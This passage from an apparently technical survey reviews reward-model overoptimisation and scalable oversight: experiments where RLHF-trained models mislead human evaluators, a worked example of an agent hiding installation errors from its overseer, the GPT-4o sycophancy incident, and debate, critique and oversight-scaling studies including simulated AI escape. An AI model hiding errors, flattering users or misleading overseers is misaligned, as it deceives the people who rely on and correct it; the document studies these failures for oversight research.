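The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, though its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

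Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain these results, because with such errors the gold score would rise whenever the reward model's score rose. Either the errors have some other distribution or the reward model fails in another way on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods of this kind, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

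A September 2026 analysis asks how far a developer can optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs. In their model, where the qualities of different outputs are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other output. The most anyone can do is pick the best of those $2M$, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A separate argument limits the gain of any policy that stays within a divergence $K$ of the starting policy. Together they give

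$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the chance that a given output is relevant to the task at hand. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every compared output is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the upper limit on the gain by only 38%.

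Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the overseer and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning or use any human labels.

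In the experiments with gold reward models, the overseer is right by definition. These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its overseer, which is a failure of premise 4. Testing premise 5 requires an overseer who can be wrong and a separate record of the truth.

### People judging outputs before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such a test with human evaluators. One task, from the QuALITY benchmark, was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. Several people working without a time limit had agreed on the benchmark's answers. The other task, from the APPS benchmark, was to write a program for a difficult coding problem. APPS has an average of 34 tests per problem.

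For reading, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B against two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a reward for passing each problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people check programs in much the same way, with about 2.4 simple tests each.

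Thirty-five people recruited online then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They judged outputs one at a time as right or wrong, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
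| Change in the share of outputs that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' accuracy fell from slightly above chance to below it. They made at least as much effort after training, still using the full three minutes on answers in the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs.

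The experiment didn't include comparisons, but the formula for someone who judges each output separately gives an estimate of the effect on them. If evaluators accept correct outputs as often as before, their accuracy on pairs with one correct output falls by half the increase in the rate at which they accept wrong outputs, or about 12 percentage points for reading and 9 for programming.

The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complex structure, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one case, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. An overseer would approve date program A in the same way.

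### A partial replication with the opposite result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. The reading model received so little of each passage during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they did not penalize wrong answers, and the model could gain only by sounding convincing. In the paper's reruns, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

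They then repeated the training against the general reward model with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they hid the passage again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so the missing passage doesn't explain the whole difference. They didn't have enough computing time to find out what else contributed.

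Wen and colleagues' reply, printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, defends the design as realistic because developers often cut long inputs to save computation, and people with limited time can't check every answer against a long source. This is a fair description of some oversight, but it limits how widely the result applies. Training seems to have favoured persuasion because correctness earned no reward, so a developer who lets the reward model see the evidence may get the opposite result.

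The critics didn't retest the task-specific reward or the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They didn't repeat the human evaluations either, and nobody else seems to have done so with newer models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly this shows up in ordinary training on paid annotators' judgments.

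### Actions the overseer does not see

Comparing outputs reveals nothing about what the overseer can't observe, and the missing passage is one example of this limit. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The overseer sees only a log, and the agent can run the CUDA installation with a setting that hides error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent skipped CUDA, or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. Suppose the overseer thinks these are equally likely.

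| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA skipped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

If the CUDA installation works half the time, trying it openly is worth 3.5 on average. Trying it with errors hidden is worth 3.0 but looks worth 4.5 to the overseer, so training on the overseer's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors. With these values, hiding errors looks better than showing them even to a suspicious overseer, unless the overseer is more than 83% sure that the installation failed when the log shows no errors.

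Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the overseer is 90% sure that a quiet log hides an error. Skipping CUDA would be best, with a true value of 1, but the overseer values it at −4.4. The overseer correctly values an open attempt at −2.5. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because this is the only way to show that it isn't hiding anything.

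Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and prove that one or the other must occur whenever training on such comparisons picks the wrong policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its value as it appears to the overseer. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which the overseer overestimates and underestimates it. Then

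$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

If the policy that looks best is actually worse than the best policy, its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger than the best policy's. Either the overseer overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an overseer whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model given their beliefs, and observations that depend only on what happened. It doesn't assume any intent to deceive, and it also covers direct preference optimization.

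More comparisons of the same logs wouldn't help, but knowing what the overseer believes on seeing each log might. In four small simulations, ordinary training found the wrong policy every time, while training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs found the right policy in three of the four. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Nobody knows precisely what a real overseer believes when reading thousands of lines of logs.

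### Effects that come later

An overseer also can't see consequences that haven't happened yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant that knows which products meet a customer's needs. If a customer wants an 8K television and none is available, the assistant can admit this or falsely claim that one of the televisions has 8K resolution. The false claim may please the customer until the television arrives without it.

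The researchers trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on comparisons of this kind, with a larger Llama model playing the customer. When the customer judged conversations as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, but on the Marketplace benchmark the model made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

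Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences before asking for a judgment. The customer decides what to buy, and a model simulates the result before the customer compares the two conversations. Trained this way, the assistant admitted when no product met the requirement, and both satisfaction and true value went up. They report that the method also did better in a study with human participants.

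The method works because the simulated result depends on what the customer buys, not on what the assistant said about it. The assistant therefore gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulation still produces wrong comparisons, and the assistant could learn to steer customers towards products that the simulation overrates.

In the shopping test, the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution. To compare two database designs, it would have to predict how each would perform with ten times as many customers, which an engineer might be able to test. To assess a claim that a training method will keep a much more capable model safe, it would already need the answer the overseer is trying to find.

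### Sycophancy

People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can make a model sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues (2023), whose results Wen and colleagues cite, found increased sycophancy in a model trained to be helpful. Training can turn users' slight preference for agreement into near-constant agreement by the model. Suppose users choose the more agreeable of two replies 60% of the time, including when it is wrong. The fitted scores of the two replies then differ by 0.41. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the training objective multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by about 58. A model that started out agreeing half the time would then agree 98% of the time.

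The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among several changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

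OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users in the trial liked the model. Users' ratings had thus shaped both the training and the trial, which is the kind of evaluation that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous.

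A thumbs-up rates one reply rather than comparing two, and OpenAI changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of these ratings. The account also comes from OpenAI itself. Still, it shows that a flaw in overseers' preferences got through training and evaluation in a major product. OpenAI noticed within days because anybody reading the replies could see the flattery. A preference for programs with a hidden fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

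### Countermeasures within training

The usual training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle closer to the starting model but did not change the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Divergence from the starting model is also a poor measure of harm. A policy that always used the one-in-a-thousand trick from the earlier example would have a divergence of 6.9, about the same as keeping the best of 2,700 outputs. Common faults require much less divergence. If a third of the starting model's programs have a fault that the overseer misses, a policy can produce only such programs at a divergence of 1.1. A penalty strict enough to prevent this would also prevent most useful changes.

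To stop early, developers need to know when true quality has peaked, and they can't learn this from the reward model's score because it may keep rising. They can test the policy at intervals on tasks with trusted answers, or use earlier experiments to predict the peak. Aouad and colleagues found the peak using gold scores, which are available only in an artificial setup. If developers instead ask the usual overseers whether the policy is still improving, they will find the point where outputs look best. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval was higher after training than before, so a developer who relied on it would have had no reason to stop.

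Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and use their average score, or the lowest. This helps with errors that differ between the models. Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with any other model's. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, which raises the real share of the apparent gain from 50% to 63%. Adding more models could not raise it above 67%. If the overseers who supplied the comparisons all preferred date program A, every reward model will learn to score it higher, so its average score will be higher too. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

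Collecting new comparisons during training can correct a reward model that fails on new kinds of output. In the trick example, a labeller who recognised the trick could mark it down as soon as the policy began to use it, and the next reward model would learn to penalise it. New comparisons fixed the Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues in this way, but not the summariser of Ziegler and colleagues, because its labellers kept preferring copied sentences.

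New comparisons also tend to be harder than old ones, because training has already selected both outputs for looking good. If the overseer is wrong more often than right, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were after the policy was trained with the task-specific reward, new judgments would push the policy further in the wrong direction. New judgments help only if the overseer can see what is wrong with the new outputs.

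## Helping the overseer compare

When an overseer can't reliably compare two outputs, scalable oversight gives them a narrower judgment that they can make reliably. For example, an overseer who wrongly prefers date program A can still confirm that it's faulty once somebody points out an interval that it handles incorrectly.

The main methods are critique, debate and decomposition. All three are meant to restore premise 2, that comparisons track the criterion, and each adds its own assumption.

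### Critique

A critic is a model that reads the outputs and describes their flaws. The overseer sees the outputs and the critique, checks the critic's claims, and picks the better output. The choice then goes into the training data like any other comparison.

In the earlier example of two long programs, the overseer found the serious flaw 20% of the time and preferred the flawed program in 70% of the remaining cases, for an accuracy of 44%. Suppose a critic independently points out the flaw 60% of the time and the overseer always confirms it. The overseer then learns of the flaw 68% of the time, and accuracy rises to 78%. This assumes that the critic never invents a convincing flaw in the better program. For critique to work, therefore, the critic must find the flaws that matter and the overseer must be able to tell real flaws from invented ones.

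*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early evidence. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that critiques written by models help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write outputs that are harder to critique. Whether critique keeps working as models improve depends on which effect is stronger.

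*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reverses the roles by having a weak overseer critique a stronger model's answer. The stronger model uses the critique to revise its answer, and training builds on the revised answer. The paper argues that giving feedback is often easier than judging a complete answer, and reports improvements on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. This may help when an overseer notices that something is wrong but can't say which answer is right. It wouldn't help with date program A, because the overseer sees nothing wrong with it.

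### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the overseer decides which made the better case. The verdict marks one answer as better. It also rewards the winning debater and penalises the loser by the same amount, so both learn to argue more effectively.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a library function, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can settle the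 argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

Debate relies on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend to this overseer than a false one. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can decide problems far harder than it could solve alone by watching a suitably structured debate, but the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

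Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the main results. Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

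These gains came partly from the experiments' design. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see it too. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains. So debate seems good at supplying missing evidence, which is useful to an overseer who doesn't have time to read everything. It is less clear that debate helps an overseer who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

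An adversarial format may also be wrong for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two adviser models work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but reduced two stronger judges' performance by 3.7% and 2.8%. The result comes from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A shared answer is also easier to accept without checking, which is a risk if both advisers make the same mistake.

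### Decomposition

Decomposition splits a hard task into questions the overseer can answer. To compare the date programs, they might ask how each one treats the year 1900 and whether 1900 was a leap year. Both questions are easy to answer, but someone has to think to ask them.

In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, developers combine the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a harder question. Once a model has learned to answer that question directly, it can help with even harder ones. In recursive reward modelling, models trained as evaluators take over parts of the judgment, and people ultimately supervise them. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

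These methods assume that the overseer can judge the parts and that somebody knows how to combine the verdicts. Small errors add up if every part has to be right. If the errors are independent, an overseer who judges each of 50 steps with 99% accuracy judges all 50 correctly only 61% of the time.

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code, where individual steps often have checkable answers. Open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers. According to the survey, it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and process reward models for agents in commercial use.

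### Sandwiching

To test whether help works, researchers need to know the right answers without revealing them to the overseer. Cotra (2021) proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who can't reliably judge its work, and that of experts, who can. Researchers give the non-experts the help being tested, then compare their verdicts with the experts'.

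For example, people without medical training might compare a model's answers to health questions. If they agree with doctors on 60% of pairs unaided and 78% with a critic's help, while doctors agree with each other on 90%, the critic has closed three-fifths of the gap. The doctors' judgments must not be used in the help or the training, because developers who need scalable oversight in practice won't have them. Bowman and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to question answering.

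Sandwiching can show that help brings non-experts up to the level of experts, but not that the same help would take experts beyond their own level. It will also miss any mistake that experts and non-experts share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that were solved after a model's training data ends. Overseers could then judge the model's attempts without knowing the solution, and their judgments could be checked against the later results instead of against experts.

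### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues ran a similar test with models as overseers and automatic checks instead of experts. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, prompted as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker judge model read the exchange and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong, so this baseline is harder to beat than the one in most earlier studies.

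The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, scored by hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, scored by an exact match with the correct grid. The researchers measured judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and another for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41, because it scores zero on incorrect solutions.

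The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarising what the others had written. It is based on a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
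| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not, though the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain to 7.3 points, because the original prompt had made the judge underrate solutions that came without a critique.

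Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, and both judges checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed together and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. The researchers call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law.

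The principle that judging is easier than producing did not predict which pairings would benefit from debate. Every strong model was better at checking solutions (76% to 91% accuracy) than at finding them (60% to 74%), even in the pairings where debate failed. The judge needs a critic that is better than the judge at checking.

Most of the benefit came from a single critique. For the largest Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.66 when it saw only the solution and 0.69 when it also saw the proposer's defence. It rose to 0.85 with the critic's opening statement and was 0.83 after a full debate. In all three successful pairings, the later rounds left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming tasks, adding a second proposer with its own solution and defence didn't produce the same benefit, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain there.

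Debate helped less when the judge was stronger. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The 122B model already had a macro-F1 of 0.80 when it saw only the solution.

In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opening scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. Developers could have got about the same labels by using the critic's verdict directly. A separate judge is useful mainly when developers don't trust the critic. The experiment didn't test that case, since nobody had trained the critics to win arguments. It also measured only label quality, without training a policy on the labels.

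An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako seemed to show that debate does harm. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the judge approved 90% of incorrect solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks, and an automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, so its approval counted as an error. Mistakes in the ground truth make a test of oversight less reliable, and a good critic will find those mistakes.

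### From single answers to pairs

The judges in this experiment labelled solutions one at a time, so its results apply only indirectly to comparisons. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions with debate than with consultancy, and rejected about the same share of correct ones. The earlier formula for judging two outputs separately implies that accuracy on pairs with one correct solution would rise by half that reduction, or about 4 to 5 points. This gain is useful, but smaller than one might expect from the macro-F1 figures.

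Separate labels also let the judge reject both solutions. Developers who still need pairs can match an accepted solution with a rejected one and leave out tasks where every solution got the same verdict.

The condition for success probably carries over to direct comparisons. A critic would have to pick the better output more often than the unaided judge does, and the judge would have to check its reasons. In a comparison, the critic can also find a small fault in one output and overlook a large one in the other. An overseer who sees one critique and no reply may then choose the wrong output with more confidence than before. Asking for critiques of both outputs should help, though the critiques may not be equally thorough.

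### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the library version example, the reviewer knew where the error was. The obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, arises when neither debater knows where the error is. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false theorem with an argument that depends on 200 smaller claims. The honest opponent knows the theorem is false, and therefore that at least one of the claims is, but finding it would take more computation than either side has. The opponent challenges several claims, finds nothing wrong with them, and loses.

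The overseer can't solve this by siding with any opponent who suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments with hidden flaws appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone setting out to produce them. One earlier solution was to require debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, which would give up the main attraction of debate.

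Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different format, prover-estimator debate.

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues in the same way until it reaches a question that a person can answer.

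The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give low probabilities to many of the 200 claims. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is wrong, and can't do so reliably without knowing which claims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with about as much computation as the prover uses.

However, the format rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a true conclusion depends on all of 100 subclaims, and the estimator lowers each probability from 100% to 99%. The chance that all of them hold falls to 37% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as zero if they aren't. An honest prover is only sure to win with a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. A program that many overlapping tests support might qualify,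 because no single test matters much. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the format rejects the answer even if it is true. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but the format could reject many true answers that depend on a long chain of reasoning.

The result is purely theoretical and assumes that people answer the final questions correctly and that training finds the best strategies for both sides. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. The error, which three of the current authors found, shows that experts can miss a flaw in a formal argument even when nobody has tried to hide it.

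### Wider gaps between overseer and model

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often weaker models succeed in overseeing stronger ones. They had models play four games: judging a debate, spotting a backdoor in a program, finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, and stopping a simulated AI from escaping. They fitted Elo ratings for each side and related them to the models' general ability.

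Success rates at a gap of 400 Elo points were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. In an ordinary contest, a player 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The figures for different games aren't directly comparable, because a debate judge who chose between the two sides at random would also be right about half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges usually judged debates more accurately, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This held on three of the four question sets tested.

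These figures allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are individually safer, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a game's rules favour the overseer so much that it beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability.

| Steps | Gap of 400 points: each step | Gap of 400 points: all steps | Gap of 800 points: all steps |
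|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 33% |

Extra steps help, but they can't make up for a wide gap. Under these assumptions, doubling the gap lowers the best achievable success rate from 58% to 33%.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified. Role-playing an escaping AI is very different from escaping, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The researchers also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The figures are better evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the gap widens than of how often it would fail in practice.

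### When experts dispute the parts

Decomposition and debate both assume that somebody can answer the questions they end in. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, argue that this may not be true of alignment research. For example, someone assessing whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model is. Experts may disagree about this however narrowly the question is worded. Splitting up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true.

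Putting the parts back together is a separate problem. Suppose ten research papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. Each paper's stated uncertainty may be correct, but an overseer who checked the papers one at a time would still be far too confident.

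Research done by AI could make such shared errors more common, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. Dependence between results can also be hard to detect, since a group of results can fail together even when no two are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods don't handle this dependence adequately. Debate, for example, treats a claim as the conclusion of a deductive argument, whereas assessing safety requires weighing many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

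They support this with arguments and examples but don't measure how large the problem is. They suggest experiments such as having non-experts use a model's help to combine correlated evidence, then comparing the results with expert answers. They also suggest having a model condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly.

### Declining to compare

An overseer who still can't tell two outputs apart could decline to choose. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed a way for judge models to do this while limiting the errors in the verdicts they do give. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities it gives to the first output. If $\bar{p}$ is this average, the judge's uncertainty is

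$$s = -\left[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\right],$$

which is 0.20 when $\bar{p}$ is 95% and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when $\bar{p}$ is 50%. The method accepts a verdict only if $s$ is below some threshold.

To set the threshold, developers need a calibration set, which is a sample of pairs with known answers. They choose the highest threshold at which the number of wrong verdicts among those accepted is at most

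$$\alpha N - 1,$$

where $N$ is the number of accepted verdicts and $\alpha$ is the error rate they will tolerate. With a target of 10% and 200 accepted verdicts, at most 19 can be wrong. Subtracting 1 allows for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. This is an example of a conformal method, which uses past errors to bound future ones without assuming anything about how the judge works.

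In tests of four judge models with a target error rate of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. Without abstention, the judges were wrong on 22% to 27% of pairs from MT-Bench and 12% to 24% of those from RewardBench. With abstention, they gave verdicts on 25% to 54% of the MT-Bench pairs and 59% to 98% of the RewardBench pairs. The judges abstained more under stricter targets, and at 5% the smallest judge gave a verdict on only 1.8% of the MT-Bench pairs. These tests counted a verdict as an error if it disagreed with a human label, so the bound limits disagreement with human judgment rather than mistakes about which output is actually better.

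The guarantee also requires new pairs to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, meaning roughly that both come from the same mix. Badshah and colleagues met this condition by splitting each benchmark at random, but it fails when later tasks are harder. Suppose a judge's confident verdicts are wrong on 4% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones. If a tenth of the accepted calibration pairs are hard, the error rate is 7.6%, which is below 10%. If half of the pairs accepted in later use are hard, the error rate is 22%, and no one could detect the change from the judge's verdicts.

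Calibrating on hard pairs would fix this, but it requires knowing the correct answers for those pairs. Training a policy also changes the mix of pairs, because its outputs come to look better to the judge. Badshah and colleagues list such shifts, including strategic behaviour by models, among the limits of their method.

Abstention works best when the judge is unsure of the pairs it would get wrong. But the judges that Li and colleagues tested on made-up claims were over 90% confident in verdicts that were barely better than chance, and the overseer who prefers date program A has no doubts either. The pairs on which a judge does abstain are mostly hard ones. Developers can pass them to a critic or an expert, or leave them out and train only on the pairs that the judge decided.

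## Learning comparisons the overseer cannot make

A developer who leaves the undecided pairs out of training still wants the model to do well on similar tasks. The rule the model learns from pairs the overseer could judge must then also hold for pairs the overseer couldn't judge, which is premise 4 applied to difficulty.

Researchers use three settings to study how a model might learn comparisons its overseer cannot make. The settings differ in what the overseer supplies. The strong model that learns from the labels is usually called the student.

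| Setting | Training labels | What researchers test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | Correct labels, but only for easy pairs | Whether the student is right about hard pairs |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weak overseer's labels for pairs of every difficulty, many of them wrong | Whether the student is more accurate than the overseer |
| Unsupervised elicitation | None | Whether making the student's answers consistent also makes them right |

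In all three settings, researchers hope that a strong model already contains much of the knowledge needed to tell which outputs are better, so that training only has to elicit it. A model trained on thousands of programs and the rules of the calendar can probably detect that date program A mishandles 1900. But if the overseer prefers A, training may still teach the model to prefer it too.

### Performance gap recovered

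The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{overseer's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{overseer's accuracy}}.$$

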